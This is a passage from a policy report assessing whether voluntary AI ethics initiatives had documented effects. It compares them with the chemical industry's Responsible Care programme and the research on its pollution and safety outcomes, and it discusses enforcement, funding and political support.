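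Four initiatives had a clear deliverable but no documented effect. Carnegie Mellon filled the professorships and started the conferences it had promised, but did not change any well-known rule or product. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because an initiative that promises a particular document is more likely to count as having produced something. An initiative with an owner can also fail to deliver, as IEEE's project on facial analysis did.

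Independent funding was less closely tied to an initiative's effect than critics of company funding might expect. Microsoft paid for the office that wrote its rulebook and then withdrew features that customers were using. The British government paid for the CDEI, which recommended a disclosure rule for public bodies. The Berkeley and Cambridge centres had money from outside the companies, but no government or company is known to have changed a rule or product because of their research.

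Money probably has more influence on what an initiative is willing to say. The Partnership on AI had rules limiting companies' control over its work, but it never opposed police use of facial recognition, which some of its founders sold. DeepMind's health reviewers criticised the company in public, and DeepMind then disbanded them.

A formal procedure helps a text stay current after the people who wrote it move on. New volunteers can take over an IEEE working group, and OECD countries updated their AI principles in 2024, five years after adopting them. But IEEE's procedure was slow, and its bias standard came out after European drafters had started their own. The OECD's experts needed only four meetings over about five months, partly because they were agreeing on broad principles rather than writing requirements an auditor could check.

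### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

All five initiatives in the table with an outside body that could at least partly require their use had some effect, while eight of the ten without one have no documented effect. This is the table's strongest pattern, but it too is partly circular. When Canada's Treasury Board made impact assessments compulsory, that one decision counted as evidence of both the outside body and the effect.

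A better test would compare many similar companies, some inside a voluntary scheme and some outside it. AI has too few large developers for that, but the American chemical industry has enough companies and unusually good records.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

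King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme's members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. American factories above a certain size have to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which gave them data on 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Roughly 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

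King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release. A facility that released 130 weighted units when similar ones usually released 100 was dirtier than expected. They combined the facility scores for each company and tracked how the results changed from year to year.

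The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they improved no faster than non-members. In the main models they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter model that compared each company with its own record over time. Its estimate depended only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

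Across the industry, toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half. An association could have made Responsible Care look like a great success by publishing only this figure. The same problem arises with AI. Company staff do far more work on fairness and transparency than in 2019, but without a comparison group, the increase is poor evidence that any code or partnership caused it.

King and Lenox thought the programme was weak partly because the chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which they could do by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. Fishermen who break an agreement to limit their catch, by contrast, soon have fewer fish. AI companies that join an ethics body have much the same choice as the chemical companies.

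### What later studies changed

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, so members may differ from non-members in ways unrelated to it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used companies' membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since those companies had not joined for the sake of the programme. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. This was a large difference, since pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year.

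The programme looks much better on safety. Over the same years, participation seems to have prevented 0.66 to 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. One likely reason is that an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner, while other people bear much of the harm from pollution. AI companies seem to behave similarly, since Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress on disclosure only where companies had a business reason for it.

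The industry responded to the criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and from 2005 every member needed third-party certification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King wrote that the reforms seemed to have helped. He and two colleagues had found that members were now more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste.

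Studies of certification itself were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

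Certification may do little when a scheme prescribes procedures and leaves the targets to the company. A factory can produce a lot of waste and still pass an inspection of its system for managing waste. IEEE 7000 has the same weakness, which certification would not fix.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice gave its own assessment to the government regulator, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The comparison is not exact, because nuclear power involved fewer companies and regulation limited competition between them. But King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary scheme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not depend on it. In a later article, King also listed impartial checks and a forum for changing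 the rules.

*Policing pollution*, the Australian Institute of Criminology's study of Responsible Care, gives another reason for penalties. Most companies might follow a voluntary code only if someone forces the few that would otherwise benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing the work to comply.

### How many AI programmes had any means of enforcement

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant compiled an Arizona State University database of 634 soft law programmes for AI. Brookings reported that only about 30 percent of them publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

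That figure includes some very mild mechanisms. According to *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the database, the mechanisms could be internal, such as a staff training course, a committee or a senior manager who championed the programme, or external, such as checks by a third party. The share with outside enforcement was therefore probably well below 30 percent, although some organisations may have had mechanisms they did not make public.

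Most of the programmes were also hard to enforce because they were principles, recommendations or strategies, which made up 79 percent of the database. Standards and certification schemes together made up 12 percent, and voluntary bans or pauses 2 percent.

Marchant argued in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) that soft law works better when people see it as legitimate and somebody can enforce it indirectly. His example was stem cell research, where leading journals publish only work that follows agreed standards, so a researcher who ignores them can lose a publication without breaking any law. The example is convincing, but the general claim can't be tested with the database, which records what programmes contained, not whether they worked. Marchant also accepted that AI companies would be harder to persuade when a guideline cut into their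 profits.

Public buyers could enforce AI standards much as journals enforce guidelines for stem cell research. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) argues for using soft law in procurement. If Vienna bought only software designed under IEEE 7000, suppliers would have to follow the standard or lose the city's business.

A buyer or regulator would still have to check. New York's task force never got a full list of the city's systems, and for a long time Canada's compulsory assessments gave a very incomplete picture of the government's automated tools. Microsoft is the main exception in the other direction, because it withdrew features under its own rulebook without an outside body forcing it to. Its managers could weaken that rulebook at any time.

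### Support that outlasts a government

Political support mattered most to the initiatives that governments ran. Congress wrote the American research plan into law, and administrations of both parties revised it. By contrast, a budget office order required federal agencies to look for discrimination in AI systems, and that requirement lasted about a year.

A law does not guarantee continuity, however. The research plan's next update was already months late by the end of October 2026. In Britain, ministers never gave the CDEI a basis in law, and a Conservative government renamed it before a Labour one dissolved the renamed body. The disclosure rule survived the change of party, perhaps because running a register is routine work that civil servants can take over.

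Japan's proposal had support from several countries, so it did not depend on one election. The United States took part in the 2016 meeting under President Obama and backed the OECD principles under President Trump. It helped that the principles were not binding. The European Parliament's request for new liability rules also outlasted the term of its author, Mady Delvaux, because the next Parliament took up the subject. Canada's directive has not been through a change of governing party, since the Liberal Party was in power when it took effect in 2019 and won again in 2025.

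### Limits of the comparison

Fifteen cases are too few to separate the effects of five causes. Even if each cause were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and some of the causes tend to occur together. The cases also overlap. Eric Horvitz helped found the Partnership on AI, paid for Stanford's study and helped start Microsoft's committee, so his energy and contacts may explain some of what looks like the result of good design.

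Much of the evidence comes from organisations describing themselves. The Partnership on AI's anniversary timeline lists its publications and the times others cited them, but no failed projects. IEEE describes its initiative's work as "increasingly integrated" into important policy processes around the world, but names none of them. Such claims may be true, but they make organisations with communications staff look more influential than those without.

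Failures often leave no record. Nobody appears to have published a final account of the Harvard and MIT fund, and a company that ignores a guideline has no reason to announce it. Some successes may be invisible too, such as the sales Horvitz said Microsoft had turned down. The table could therefore overstate or understate what the initiatives achieved.

Above all, we do not know what would have happened without the initiatives. Canada might have built its assessment from older privacy reviews, and Microsoft might have dropped emotion recognition because of outside criticism. AI companies do not have to publish figures on harm the way factories must report toxic releases, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's study for them. Even with ten years of such figures, King and Lenox could not settle whether Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement or made no difference.
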